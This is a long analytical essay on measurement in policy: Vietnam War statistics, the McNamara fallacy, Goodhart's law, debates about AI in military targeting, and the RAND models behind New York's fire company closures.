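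The study covers hamlets that planners bombed because of a marginally lower score. It cannot show whether strikes on known, valuable targets worked, because planners would have bombed those whatever the score. A broader comparison of two military regions is suggestive. In the northernmost region, the Marines placed small units in villages and built schools and roads, while the Army relied on firepower in the region to the south. Near the boundary, hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer attacks, and their residents thought better of both the United States and the South Vietnamese government. The two services also differed in other ways, so firepower may not explain the whole gap.

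### When a metric informs and when it corrupts

Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, model a conflict between information and incentives. A commander may want a figure both to learn how the war is going and to motivate subordinates, but using it to motivate them can make it less informative.

Suppose two battalions each kill 50 enemy soldiers in a month. Both commanders will probably report about 50 if nothing depends on the count, but if promotion depends on it, one may report 80 while the other still reports 50. Headquarters could correct for this if every commander added the same 30 bodies, but scrupulous officers add none. The ranking then reflects willingness to lie, and the Army promotes the officer who inflated his count.

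Inspectors who could catch false body counts had no way to detect a change in how a battalion spent its time. Suppose a battalion kills two enemy soldiers each day it hunts them. If it hunts for 10 days and guards villages for 20, its commander will report 20 dead. If it hunts for all 30 days, he can honestly report 60. The count is still accurate, but it becomes a worse guide to whether the government is gaining control. Askonas suggests that the body count would have remained a valuable measure if MACV could somehow have collected it in complete secrecy.

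The revised hamlet score came closer to that ideal. The advisers knew the questions, but the probabilities were secret and nobody in the field saw the unrounded scores, so it would have been very hard to push a hamlet over a threshold on purpose. Planners used the score to choose targets without knowing what their bombs did to the hamlets they hit, so the cycle of bombing and falling scores could occur without anyone cheating. MACV already had most of the data it needed to measure the effects of the bombing. In 2011 the political scientists Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas found that bombing in September 1969 had increased Viet Cong activity in the months that followed. Dell and Querubin later covered a longer period and many more outcomes, and the rounding gave them a more convincing control group.

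## The McNamara fallacy: what it says and whether its examples bear it out

The *McNamara fallacy* is the mistake of ignoring, and eventually denying, whatever cannot easily be measured. Writers usually illustrate it with Vietnam War body counts, and many assume that it began as a comment on the war. *The McNamara Fallacy* (2018), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, dates the fallacy to 1972, as many accounts do.

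The pollster Daniel Yankelovich had used the term on October 15, 1971, in "The New Odds", a speech to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York. The magazine *Sales Management* printed his remarks a month later. He was warning marketers against relying too heavily on measurement. Saigon fell in 1975, so the speech cannot have been a verdict on how the war ended. Yankelovich also said that the strengths of McNamara's method had been "justly celebrated in business and in government", but he objected to taking it too far.

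David Hackett Fischer described the idea before it was named after McNamara. In *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), he called it the "quantitative fallacy", the assumption that facts matter in proportion to how easily one can quantify them.

### The four steps

Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the magazine's wording. Yankelovich set out what happens when people apply "the McNamara discipline" too literally:

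1. They measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes.
2. They disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary value, which is artificial and misleading.
3. They presume that the rest isn't very important, which is blindness.
4. They say that the rest doesn't exist, which is suicide.

The first step is a sensible way to save effort, and the second can be. Suppose an option's full worth is *M* + *U*, where *M* is the part an official can measure and *U* is the part he can't. If option A beats option B on *M*, he can choose A on that basis alone and still be right, as long as A's lead in *M* is larger than B's lead in *U*. When A saves $10 million more than B, he only has to judge whether B's other advantages are worth more than $10 million, which is much easier than pricing them exactly. Leaving *U* out becomes a mistake when he never asks that question. Paxson's bomber study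 made this mistake by ignoring the lives of the crews. Giving *U* an arbitrary value can also be useful if the analyst labels it as a guess and tries several others. Leaving *U* out sets it to zero, which is also arbitrary and often a worse guess.

The third step is a logical error. How easily something can be measured depends on the available instruments, while its importance depends on the objective, so being hard to measure is not evidence that something is unimportant. The unmeasured part may still be unimportant, but showing that requires separate evidence.

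The fourth step is usually an error of fact. Failing to detect something is evidence that it is absent only if the search would probably have found it. In 1963, South Vietnam's coastal patrols detected none of the trawlers that were there.

A person can take one of these steps without taking the next. So a critic who accuses someone of the whole fallacy has to show that that person thought the missing factor didn't matter, not just that they left it out of a table.

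### Three similar mistakes

A cancer researcher commits the McNamara fallacy if he judges a drug only by how long it stops tumors from growing and dismisses patients' quality of life because it is harder to measure. This is a fallacy even if nobody cheats and the tumor measurements are accurate.

Goodhart's law describes a measure that becomes less reliable because people are judged by it, as when officers in Vietnam inflated body counts to win promotion. The streetlight effect is a bias in where people search. It is named after a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Allied planners nearly made this mistake when they found most submarines close to shore, where their aircraft did most of their flying.

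*Surrogation* happens when people forget that a measure is only a proxy for what they want. For example, a bank that wants lasting relationships with its customers may count the accounts each customer holds. Its managers surrogate if they come to think that opening another account is the same as improving the relationship. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler found in a 2012 experiment that people surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

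### The case against McNamara

The former CIA officer Harold Ford records in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* that McNamara told a reporter in May 1962, "Every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war." Two months later, McNamara told officials that, conservatively speaking, the Viet Cong would no longer be a significant force by late 1965.

The best-known story about him also dates from 1962. McNamara was listing measures for tracking the war when Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general who specialized in guerrilla warfare, told him to add an "x-factor". McNamara wrote this down in pencil and asked what it meant. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara erased it and said sarcastically that Lansdale couldn't measure it.

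Rufus Phillips, who had worked for Lansdale in Vietnam, published this story in *Why Vietnam Matters* (2008), 46 years after the meeting. Even if he had every detail right, the story would show McNamara taking the second step and perhaps the third. McNamara was also wrong about what could be measured. Robert Komer writes in *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972) that opinion surveys in the countryside later added greatly to American understanding.

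David Halberstam also recounts in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that Desmond FitzGerald, a senior CIA official, was briefing McNamara every week in 1964. After McNamara kept pressing him for more numbers, FitzGerald told him that most of the statistics were meaningless and that the war would be much harder than people thought. McNamara nodded curtly and never asked him for another briefing.

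Halberstam despised McNamara, whom he called a fool, and FitzGerald had died in 1967. The date also looks wrong, since William Colby had replaced FitzGerald as head of the CIA's operations in the Far East by May 1963. The conversation may still have happened, perhaps a year or two earlier. Halberstam had a better witness for McNamara's visit to Da Nang in 1965. A Marine colonel noticed that McNamara was not taking in his briefing and switched to presenting everything as numbers and percentages. Jack Raymond of *The New York Times* had to leave the tent because he was laughing. McNamara later told Raymond that the colonel was one of the finest officers he had ever met.

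Together these accounts are fairly strong evidence that McNamara preferred numerical information, especially early in the war, but weaker evidence that he believed whatever the numbers showed.

### Numbers that nobody wanted

On October 2, 1963, the White House announced that McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor expected most of the American military task to be complete by the end of 1965. *Pentagon Papers Part IV B 4*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, notes that the public took the announcement as a firm prediction. Three weeks later, the State Department's intelligence bureau circulated the memorandum that made McNamara furious.

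According to the memorandum's abstract, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, enemy casualties, weapons losses and defections had been falling since July while enemy attacks had been rising, and the government's military position might have slipped back by six months to a year. The bureau itself called the statistics "neither thoroughly trustworthy nor entirely satisfactory as criteria". It had taken them all from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which got them from MACV, according to *The Trouble With Diem*, the State Department's later review of the bureau's work.

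The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff protested strongly, arguing that the confidence and fighting efficiency of South Vietnam's forces had risen. Both are much harder to measure than weapons losses. The bureau answered that a South Vietnamese deputy corps commander feared up to 80 percent of his troops might desert. In this dispute, McNamara's own department used intangibles to argue against the kind of statistics he usually trusted.

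A more innocent explanation for his anger is that he may have objected mainly to another department making military assessments, which the bureau conceded were basically the Defense Department's job. But someone who put numbers above everything else would still have wanted to know whether these numbers were right. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1*, MACV's own report for 1963, available in Washington by February 1964, showed downward trends in almost every area.

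Officials treated unwelcome judgments in much the same way. In February 1963 a draft intelligence estimate warned of poor morale, weak leadership and a lack of trust between peasants and soldiers. The CIA's director, John McCone, sent it back and told the drafters to consult senior policymakers. The version issued in April declared that "Communist progress has been blunted". Officials had set aside the draft's warnings about intangibles, and no statistic had led them to do so. Harold Ford counts this episode among the distortions of intelligence that contributed to the failure of Kennedy's policy.

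By 1967 McNamara was one of the doubters. In April he asked the CIA for regular estimates of enemy strength, although counting enemy troops was normally the military's job. The official figures badly needed checking. Moïse points out that MACV put the enemy's political personnel at 39,175 in January 1966 and kept that exact figure until October 1967. In May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, was ready to double that figure and raise the count of guerrillas and militia by more than half, but Westmoreland blocked the change.

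In August, Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, warned Washington that including the militias would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when the press had been given about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success," he wrote, and he warned that reporters would draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion. He had a point, because counting men who had been there all along does not mean that an army has grown. But MACV could have dealt with this by correcting the earlier totals as well.

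MACV officers told a visiting CIA team in September that the militias were hard to classify, that there was little solid evidence about them, and that they had no great military importance. This sounds much like Yankelovich's second and third steps. Yet the CIA had brought estimates of the militias' size, and Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended MACV's position, later admitted to a CIA analyst that he had never believed MACV's ceiling of 300,000. The two sides finally agreed on 249,000 military personnel, listed 85,000 political cadres separately, and gave no number for the militias.

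McNamara probably had too much faith in numbers in 1962, but the 1963 and 1967 disputes arose because officials had enough power over the figures to reject those that contradicted their public position. Telling them to respect intangibles would not have helped, since they were willing to use intangibles as an excuse.

### Komer's rival explanation

Komer, who ran American support for pacification in 1967 and 1968, thought the main problem was how large organizations behave. Officials in Washington often understood the political nature of the war, he argues, and their policy papers called for a mixed military and political effort. But the U.S. Army had trained and equipped itself to fight the Soviets in central Europe, so it fought that way in Vietnam. The Air Force and Navy preferred Phantom jets to propeller aircraft partly because using Phantoms in Vietnam got the services more of them.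 Ambitious officers wanted to command American units because advising a village militia would not help their careers.

Komer's most useful evidence is the budget. In fiscal 1968 the United States spent almost $14 billion on bombing and offensive operations but only $850 million on pacification, economic development and repairing war damage, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The McNamara fallacy cannot easily explain this gap, because dollars are among the easiest things to count. Komer argues that pacification received so little because no powerful agency regarded it as its main business.

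He also agrees with Enthoven and Smith that there was too little analysis of the war. MACV collected casualty ratios mainly as signs of progress and made little attempt to find out which operations worked. The Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office did study the strategy of attrition, and its findings on how hard it would be to win that way influenced the decisions in 1967 and 1968 to stop adding troops. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs complained formally about the office's Vietnam work at least twice.

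Komer admits that it is hard to judge one's own performance objectively. He ran pacification, so his conclusion that it deserved more resources is convenient for him. He also took part in the 1967 dispute, arguing against putting any number on the militias because the total would be politically unacceptable.

His theory explains why the Army kept fighting the same way for years, including after McNamara had left. It explains less well why a general would judge officers by body count rather than, say, captured weapons. The two explanations fit together, since an army organized to destroy enemy units will tend to count what it destroys.

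### Does judgment catch what numbers miss?

People who tell the stories about Lansdale and FitzGerald usually assume that an experienced person can see what a table leaves out. The State Department's intelligence bureau did see such things in 1963. In June it judged that the conflict between South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, and the country's Buddhists might threaten him more than the communist insurgency did, and that his most likely successor was a military junta or the vice president. In September it predicted that the war effort would slowly erode, though this would not show at first. The generals killed Diem in November and put one of their own in charge, with the vice president in their government.

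But FitzGerald's warning is famous partly because he turned out to be right, and other people with plenty of experience were badly wrong. In early 1963 Admiral Felt predicted victory within three years. In May General Paul Harkins, who commanded MACV, said the Viet Cong's back would be broken within another year.

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with formulas more systematically. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple statistical rules had predicted the same things, such as whether a parolee would commit another crime. The rules did at least as well in all but one. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. The statistical method was clearly more accurate in 63, the experts were in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the rules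 were about 10 percent more accurate. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which is a reason for caution about impressions from a field visit.

Later research had similar results. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that the same information about job applicants had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance when employers combined it by formula, but only 0.28 when they combined it by judgment. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock found that simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than most of the 284 experts whose political forecasts he had collected.

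These results don't vindicate MACV's statistics. The successful rules came from many past cases with known outcomes, and nobody had a large set of similar, finished wars from which to learn how a kill ratio relates to victory. Somebody also has to decide what a formula should predict and which facts it should include. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, correctly in most weeks, that a professor will go to the movies. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should overrule it. Diem's quarrel with the Buddhists was likewise a reason to overrule the statistics. But experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find such exceptions too often.

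A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn suggests how to combine expert judgment with statistics. Three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated nine features of each and then judged the overall severity of the disease. Their overall judgments did not predict how long patients lived, but a statistical combination of their nine ratings did. The pathologists could recognize features that mattered but were poor at combining them. By this reasoning, McNamara should have kept Lansdale's x-factor on the list and asked several people who knew the villages to rate it every month.

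### The fallacy in debates about military AI

Critics of military AI use the McNamara fallacy to warn that software will draw commanders' attention to whatever it can count. Stephen Pimentel titled his April 2025 *UnHerd* essay *How Data Wrecked American Warfare*. The Vietnam record does not support a charge as broad as that title, because analysts working with data were among the first to report that the war was going badly.

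Emelia Probasco and colleagues gave more specific advice in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They say commanders should set clear limits on what a system may help decide, train its users, and watch for biased data and for operators who trust the system too much. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't measure how often such failures occur.

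The evidence about speed is better. In a 2024 study of the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, Probasco reported that about 20 people using the Maven targeting software could match the output of a cell of more than 2,000 people that worked during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a large gain in staff productivity, but the number of targets processed, like the number of junks searched, measures effort and not whether the targets were worth hitting.

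The closest parallel to the body count comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* what six Israeli intelligence officers had told him about an AI system they had worked with, called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, that superiors pressed them for more targets, and that they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each name. They also said a check had found the system wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would be 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

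If the officers' accounts are accurate, they show pressure for numbers and very cursory review. They don't show that the software made more mistakes than officers would have made without it, and research since Meehl gives reason not to assume that it did. To find out, an army would have to test both on the same cases and check the results against evidence that neither had been given. Even if a system identified every militant correctly, that would not show whether killing them brought the war closer to its objective.

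## Fire company closures in New York and the models behind them

The New York City-RAND Institute took RAND's methods from defense into city government. John Lindsay, who became mayor in 1966, had hired about 50 analysts and administrators to reform the city's bureaucracy. His budget director, Frederick Hayes, wanted even more analysis because fires, crime and drug use were rising quickly. Hayes asked the Ford Foundation to pay for a research organization devoted to New York. When that failed, he went to RAND, which was looking for civilian work. RAND began studying the fire department in January 1968. The partnership became a formal institute in 1969 and closed in September 1975.

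*Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives the modelers' account of the fire project, which Kolesar worked on. Alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources barely grew. Some companies, which are crews with their own engine or ladder truck, went out more than 8,000 times a year, nearly once an hour. The department mainly wanted a new communications system, because its alarms still traveled over a telegraph network from the days of horse-drawn engines. The researchers worked on that and also persuaded the chiefs to let them study where companies should be and how many should go to each alarm. They rode to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up five years of punched cards that nobody had analyzed.

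In July 1967 the department put a second company, Engine 85, into Engine 82's firehouse in the South Bronx, expecting to halve Engine 82's workload. But in 1968 Engine 82 was still the busiest company in the city, and Engine 85 was the second busiest. This was partly because alarms were rising everywhere and partly because of the dispatching rules. Dispatchers had to send three engines and two ladder trucks to an alarm if that many were free, but could send as few as one of each if not. The new company therefore spent much of its time as an unneeded second or third engine at trash fires and false alarms. The institute's remedy was *adaptive response*, sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably minor.

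### From lives and buildings to miles

The department aimed to save lives and buildings. Nobody could calculate how many deaths would follow from closing a particular company, so the researchers used response time as their main proxy. They estimated travel time, the part of response time that depends on firehouse locations, from driving distance.

They used stopwatches to test how travel time varied with distance. The firefighters' union resisted, and some of the watches hit firehouse walls or fell off trucks without explanation. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* reports the resulting model. On a short trip, an engine is still gathering speed, so time grows with the square root of distance. On a longer trip, it reaches a cruising speed, and each extra mile adds the same time. Traffic and the hour of day seemed to have only minor effects. This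 finding later drew ridicule, although the full report recorded speeds about 20 percent lower between 8 and 9 in the morning.

The link between time and losses was much less certain. The institute's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) examined it using records of 115,000 structural fires from 1968 to 1970. Between 3 and 7 percent of the fires had already destroyed more than 15 percent of the building's contents when the dispatcher sent the first company, so in the great majority there was still a lot to save. But RAND published the study after the city had made nearly all its closings.

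### The square-root law

After days in a room papered with maps of firehouses and fires, Kolesar asked why there was no simple law for how many fire companies a city needed. Edward Blum, who led the project, replied at once that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies, because "distance is the square root of area".

Suppose that a district has area *A* and *n* companies free to respond, spread fairly evenly. Each one covers an area of *A*/*n*. A square of that area has sides of length √(*A*/*n*), and if the square grows or shrinks, every distance inside it changes in the same proportion. The average distance from an alarm to the nearest free company is therefore

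*D* = *c* × √(*A*/*n*)

where *c* depends on the street plan and the placing of the firehouses. If companies are scattered at random and engines can drive in a straight line, *c* is 0.5. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked the formula against theory, simulations and actual measurements.

A company that is out at one fire can't respond to another, so *n* must count only the free ones. Kolesar's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* estimates the number free as *N* − *λS*, where *N* is the number of companies stationed in the district, *λ* is the number of alarms an hour, and *S* is the total company time, in hours, that each alarm takes. If there are seven alarms an hour and each occupies one company for an hour, seven companies will be busy on average.

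The table's example is a district of 9 square miles that closes two of its 12 companies. It uses *c* = 0.5 and a simplified version of the institute's travel-time equation, 0.65 minutes plus 1.7 minutes a mile. Insurance raters still use RAND's equation, according to MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, a guide for towns in Tennessee.

| Companies busy | Free companies, before and after | Average trip, before and after | Increase in distance | Extra travel time |
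|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, then 9 | 0.45, then 0.50 miles | 11% | 5 seconds |
| 7 | 5, then 3 | 0.67, then 0.87 miles | 29% | 20 seconds |

The same two closings added four times as much delay in the busier district. Assuming that fire companies are usually free understates the harm of closing them, especially in the places with the most fires.

Averages over a whole day can hide this. Suppose that one company is busy for 16 hours of the day and seven are busy for the other eight hours. The daily average is three, and with that average the formula predicts that trips will lengthen by 13 percent. But if the number of alarms rises in proportion to the number of busy companies, more than three-quarters of the alarms come in the busy eight hours, and the average trip lengthens by 26 percent. In the Bronx, about half the companies were typically out at 8 o'clock on a summer evening.

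The modelers knew all this, and their formulas allowed for it. Yet the siting model the city relied on after 1975 calculated "static" response times, as if every company were waiting in its firehouse. Even a correct arrival time for the first engine is an incomplete measure, because a serious fire needs several companies. *The Relationship between Fire-Fighting Unit Availability and the Number of Units Dispatched* (Ignall and Urbach, 1975) showed that under common dispatching rules a busy district gets fewer units per alarm than a quiet one. In the example, the district with seven companies busy can send five to a fire before the closings and only three afterward.

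### Which companies closed

In August 1972 the department cut the standard first response to a street alarm from three engines and two ladder trucks to two of each. On November 8 the fire commissioner, Robert Lowery, announced that the department would close six engine companies and move seven other units in two weeks. According to *Maye v. Lindsay* (Stewart, 1972), a federal judge's ruling on an attempt to stop the plan, two of the closings and five of the moves were in "ghetto areas". The number of engines serving Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant would fall from 72 to 67.

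John O'Hagan, the department's chief since 1964, succeeded Lowery in 1973, and in November 1974 he announced eight more closings. The city was in a budget crisis, and the new mayor, Abraham Beame, had wanted twelve, but O'Hagan bargained him down by giving up two small fireboats and other auxiliary units. Opponents went to court again, and their witnesses testified that seven of the eight companies served areas where 90 to 99 percent of residents belonged to minorities. Cannella (1974), in *Towns v. Beame*, doubted that more than five did, but accepted the figure of seven for the sake of argument and still refused to stop the closings.

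In July 1975 the city laid off 1,600 firefighters and closed 21 companies, then reopened all of them within 17 days as money arrived. It closed seven more in November, none in the Bronx. These figures come from Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, the chief's daughter, in a rebuttal of Joe Flood's *The Fires* (2010), the best-known book on the closures. She has an obvious interest in her father's reputation, but she cites court files and annual reports that anyone can check. Flood says 26 companies closed that July and only 13 reopened within a week.

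Counts of the closures differ partly because a company could close on paper but keep operating under another number. In 1972 the second section of Ladder 27 in the Bronx became Ladder 58 at the same address, and counting that as a closing exaggerates the cuts. In Wolfe's tally, the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five, but the tally starts in 1965 and so includes companies the department added before the cuts began. By Green and Kolesar's count, the city had closed 24 company locations by 1978 and permanently disbanded ten of the companies.

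### Who made the list

O'Hagan explained in a sworn statement how the department chose the eight companies in 1974. It divided the city into 21 regions and sorted them into seven types by fire hazard and alarm pattern. An allocation model developed with the institute then identified regions where the average response time was unusually low compared with similar regions. Officers selected companies within those regions after calculating the effect on distances, times and workloads. They had to make this choice themselves because the model could not evaluate specific locations, as *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) warned.

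Comparing regions of the same type was sensible, since the South Bronx and suburban Queens should not have the same coverage. But if every region of one type is short of companies, the comparison will still make some of them look well supplied.

The model's users also had to decide what was fair, through a setting that balanced the shortest average travel time for the whole city against equal travel times in every region. Suppose two districts of the same size share 20 free companies, and one has eight times as many alarms as the other. By the square-root law, equal travel times require ten companies in each. The shortest average over all alarms requires 16 in the busy district and four in the quiet one, because the best number is proportional to *λ*^(2/3) × *A*^(1/3). Lowery had told the court in 1972 that the purpose of moving companies was to "equalize and improve" fire protection. Where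 busy districts already had more companies per square mile, a city that moved toward equality would take companies from them, even if nobody intended to harm their residents.

Flood argues that politics corrupted the list. He quotes Elmer Chapman, an aide to O'Hagan, as saying that when O'Hagan disliked a model's answer he would have it run again. Running a model repeatedly with different assumptions is normal practice, so the quote doesn't show that O'Hagan was looking for a particular answer. Flood also cites Chapman for the claim that neighborhoods with prominent residents kept their firehouses. Wolfe reports that Chapman believes Flood misquoted him about the neighborhoods, and points to an engine company in Rockaway, Queens, that closed on schedule in 1972 despite a state assemblyman's letter to the mayor.

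Politics did affect some closings. Green and Kolesar themselves write that many other considerations came into play, "some overtly political". After the city closed Engine 212 in Brooklyn in November 1975, residents occupied the firehouse and eventually got the company back. Organized residents could therefore override an analysis, but this doesn't establish that O'Hagan secretly altered the models' results, and Flood's evidence that he did is thin.

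The models helped the city in court. Cannella accepted that the department had chosen the eight companies solely from "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data". He also said it was not the court's job to judge whether the closings were wise, so his ruling is not evidence that the models were right.

### The case against the closures

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study urban health, obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and have campaigned against the closings ever since. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), they blame the fires of the 1970s "in large part" on the institute's recommendations. They argue that the analysts should have studied deaths, injuries, damage and workloads directly instead of calculated travel times. They also object that the analysts validated their formulas only by comparing them with a simulation. After the cuts, they say, nearly every measured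 indicator of firefighting got much worse.

The first objection is the strongest, for the reasons given above about the link between time and losses. The second is partly wrong, since Kolesar and Blum also used real measurements. But *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* (Ignall, Kolesar and Walker, 1978) confirms that the team relied heavily on simulation, and a formula can match a simulation because both omit the same factor.

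The Wallaces also proposed how a small loss of fire protection could do great damage. In their account, a fire that spreads ruins more of a building, and tenants leave. The empty building attracts more fires, and neighboring buildings begin to empty too. Displaced families crowd into the next district, where the housing wears out and burns too. In a 1990 article in *Social Science & Medicine*, Rodrick Wallace argued that this destruction scattered communities in the Bronx and contributed to violent deaths, drug abuse and the spread of AIDS. His evidence was mainly that these problems followed the burned-out housing in time and place. Poverty and unemployment were concentrated in the same districts, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the fires from such evidence, let alone the effect of the closures.

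Some critics go further and say that officials meant to drive poor residents out. The Riverdale Press' *Plague on our houses returns* cites letters between the institute's staff and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, President Nixon's urban adviser, who used the institute's fire data in his 1970 memo recommending "benign neglect" of racial issues. In 1976, after most of the closings, New York's housing administrator, Roger Starr, publicly proposed "planned shrinkage" of services in declining neighborhoods. The documents show that influential people were willing to give up on these neighborhoods, but not that this affected which companies were closed.

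Flood concentrates on the second sections, such as Engine 85, that the department had added to busy firehouses. He reports that after Engine 46 in the Bronx lost its second section, it went to 40 percent more working fires that year and 90 percent more within five years. This is good evidence that the remaining firefighters had to work harder, but we can infer little from it about damage, because when one of two companies leaves a firehouse, the other will go to more fires even if the number of fires in the neighborhood stays the same. The count also gives a trash fire the same weight as a burning tenement.

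Flood's claim that one Bronx census tract went from 836 buildings in 1970 to nine in 1980 is wrong, though New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* repeats it. The census counted 836 housing units, not buildings, in the tract in 1970, and 1,009 in 1980. Still, by Wolfe's count, 38 of the Bronx's 340 tracts lost at least half their housing units over the decade, and the borough lost nearly 303,000 residents.

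### The modelers' defense

The Wallaces attacked the models in *Management Science* in 1980. Jan Chaiken, Edward Ignall, Kolesar and Warren Walker replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces had been making the same allegations for more than three years. The modelers' main defense was that the mayor's office decided how much to cut, and the models only helped the department find the cuts that would do the least harm. They estimated that the fire project cost the city about $500,000 a year, less than a single fire company, and saved $5 million.

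The city kept the same number of fire companies on duty day and night, although alarms peaked in the evening. The modelers had also proposed several ways to put more companies on duty at the busiest hours, but the firefighters' union defeated all of them. These proposals are an important point in the modelers' favor, because they would have added companies during the hours when closings do the most harm.

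Other areas gained from the changes. The department moved one company from Brooklyn to Staten Island, where the population was growing, and turned a Manhattan squad into a ladder company for the South Bronx. Adaptive response kept more companies free for serious fires. Some poor districts also kept six firefighters on each truck when crews elsewhere fell to five. An analysis that counts companies can miss changes in crew size. During the fiscal crisis, the department lost 19 percent of its workforce but only 7 percent of its companies.

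Defenders also point to other causes of the fires. Middle-class residents had been leaving the Bronx since the 1950s, and landlords were abandoning buildings that no longer made money. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* reviews a recent book in which the historian Bench Ansfield argues that landlords burned their own buildings, and finds the argument persuasive. Flood puts arson at less than 7 percent of fires even in the late 1970s, but fire marshals investigated only some of the suspicious ones. In 1977 Francis Cruthers, a senior chief, estimated that full investigation would show that 25 to 40 percent of structural fires were deliberate, or roughly 13,000 to 20,000 that year. The number of confirmed cases, 3,600 to 4,600 a year, depended partly on how many marshals the city employed.

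### What the records can and cannot separate

The closures cannot have started the fires, because alarms had almost doubled by 1968, four years before the first round of closings, when the department was still adding companies. This timing rules out the explanation in *A revealing account of the first time computer modeling met City Hall*, Penguin Random House's summary of Flood's book, which says that fires displaced more than 600,000 people, "all thanks to" the withdrawal of fire protection.

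The closures could still have made the fires worse. The department's annual reports, as Wolfe reproduces them, allow a rough comparison between 1969, before the cuts, and 1976:

| Structural fires | 1969 | 1976 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 10,937 | 13,996 | +28% |
| Rest of the city | 36,555 | 42,814 | +17% |
| Bronx, vacant buildings | 1,885 | 4,613 | +145% |
| Bronx, all other buildings | 9,052 | 9,383 | +4% |

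Nearly all of the increase in fires in the Bronx was in vacant buildings, although the 1976 figure also includes partly vacant buildings in poor condition. This fits equally well with the defenders' account, in which owners abandoned buildings that then burned, and the Wallaces' account, in which badly fought fires emptied the buildings. By 1978 structural fires in the Bronx had fallen to 10,054, although most of the lost companies had not returned. This is evidence against the closures being the main cause, unless fires fell because too few buildings were left to burn.

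The death figures are also inconclusive. Civilian deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department had the most firefighters, and had fallen to 245 by 1975. Wolfe cites a study that found 6.1 deaths per thousand structural fires from 1958 to 1971 and 5.4 from 1972 to 1978. If slower responses had made the typical fire deadlier, this rate should have risen, unless something else offset the effect, such as the growing share of fires in empty buildings. But if the closures led to more fires, as the Wallaces believe, deaths could have increased even if the rate stayed the same.

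A better test would compare damage per fire near the companies that closed with damage near similar companies that stayed open, before and after each closing. In Vietnam, the rounding of hamlet scores happened to create two comparable groups. The New York closings did not, because officers chose the companies partly because they expected the effects to be small. The July 1975 closings were sudden but too brief to show much. Still, the records for a careful comparison existed. The institute had already matched damage to distance for 115,000 fires from 1968 to 1970, and the same method could have been applied to the fires that followed each round of closings.

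## Wicked problems and systems analysis in social policy

In August 1965, President Johnson told civilian agencies to adopt the program budgeting that Hitch had introduced at the Pentagon. Each large agency had to send the Bureau of the Budget an annual plan in this format, with memoranda justifying its main choices. Radin's *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* reports that reformers assumed the new policy analysis units would sit at the top of each agency and serve its senior executives.

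In June 1971 the bureau's successor told agencies that they no longer had to submit most of these documents, in a memorandum that did not mention the system by name. In *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), the political scientist Allen Schick blamed the system's end on the rush to install it everywhere at once and on the reformers' disregard for the people who already prepared budgets.

### The price of a life at the health department

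The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare produced some of the best-known work of the period. In 1966 its analysts compared ways of preventing deaths from disease and accidents. They estimated that a campaign to persuade drivers to wear seat belts would prevent one death for every $87 spent, while screening for cervical cancer would prevent one for every $3,470.

Arthritis rarely kills anyone, so a department that judged programs by deaths prevented would have spent nothing on it. The analysts also added up the medical costs and lost earnings that each program would prevent. By that measure, arthritis treatment returned about $42 for each dollar and cervical screening about $9, but it placed little value on the lives of people who had stopped working.

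The $87 figure depended on how many drivers would respond to publicity. Leon Robertson and colleagues tested the effect of publicity in a 1974 study, using a cable television system that could show different commercials to different households. One group of households saw messages about seat belts for nine months, but its drivers wore seat belts no more often than the others. A different campaign might have worked better, but the $87 estimate was one of the least certain in the comparison as well as the most attractive.

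The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1967) had already distinguished, in *PPBS*, between "pure efficiency", meeting a fixed objective at the lowest cost, and "mixed efficiency", in which the analyst alters the objective to suit the available resources. An analyst who switches the measure from deaths to earnings likewise changes what the department is trying to achieve.

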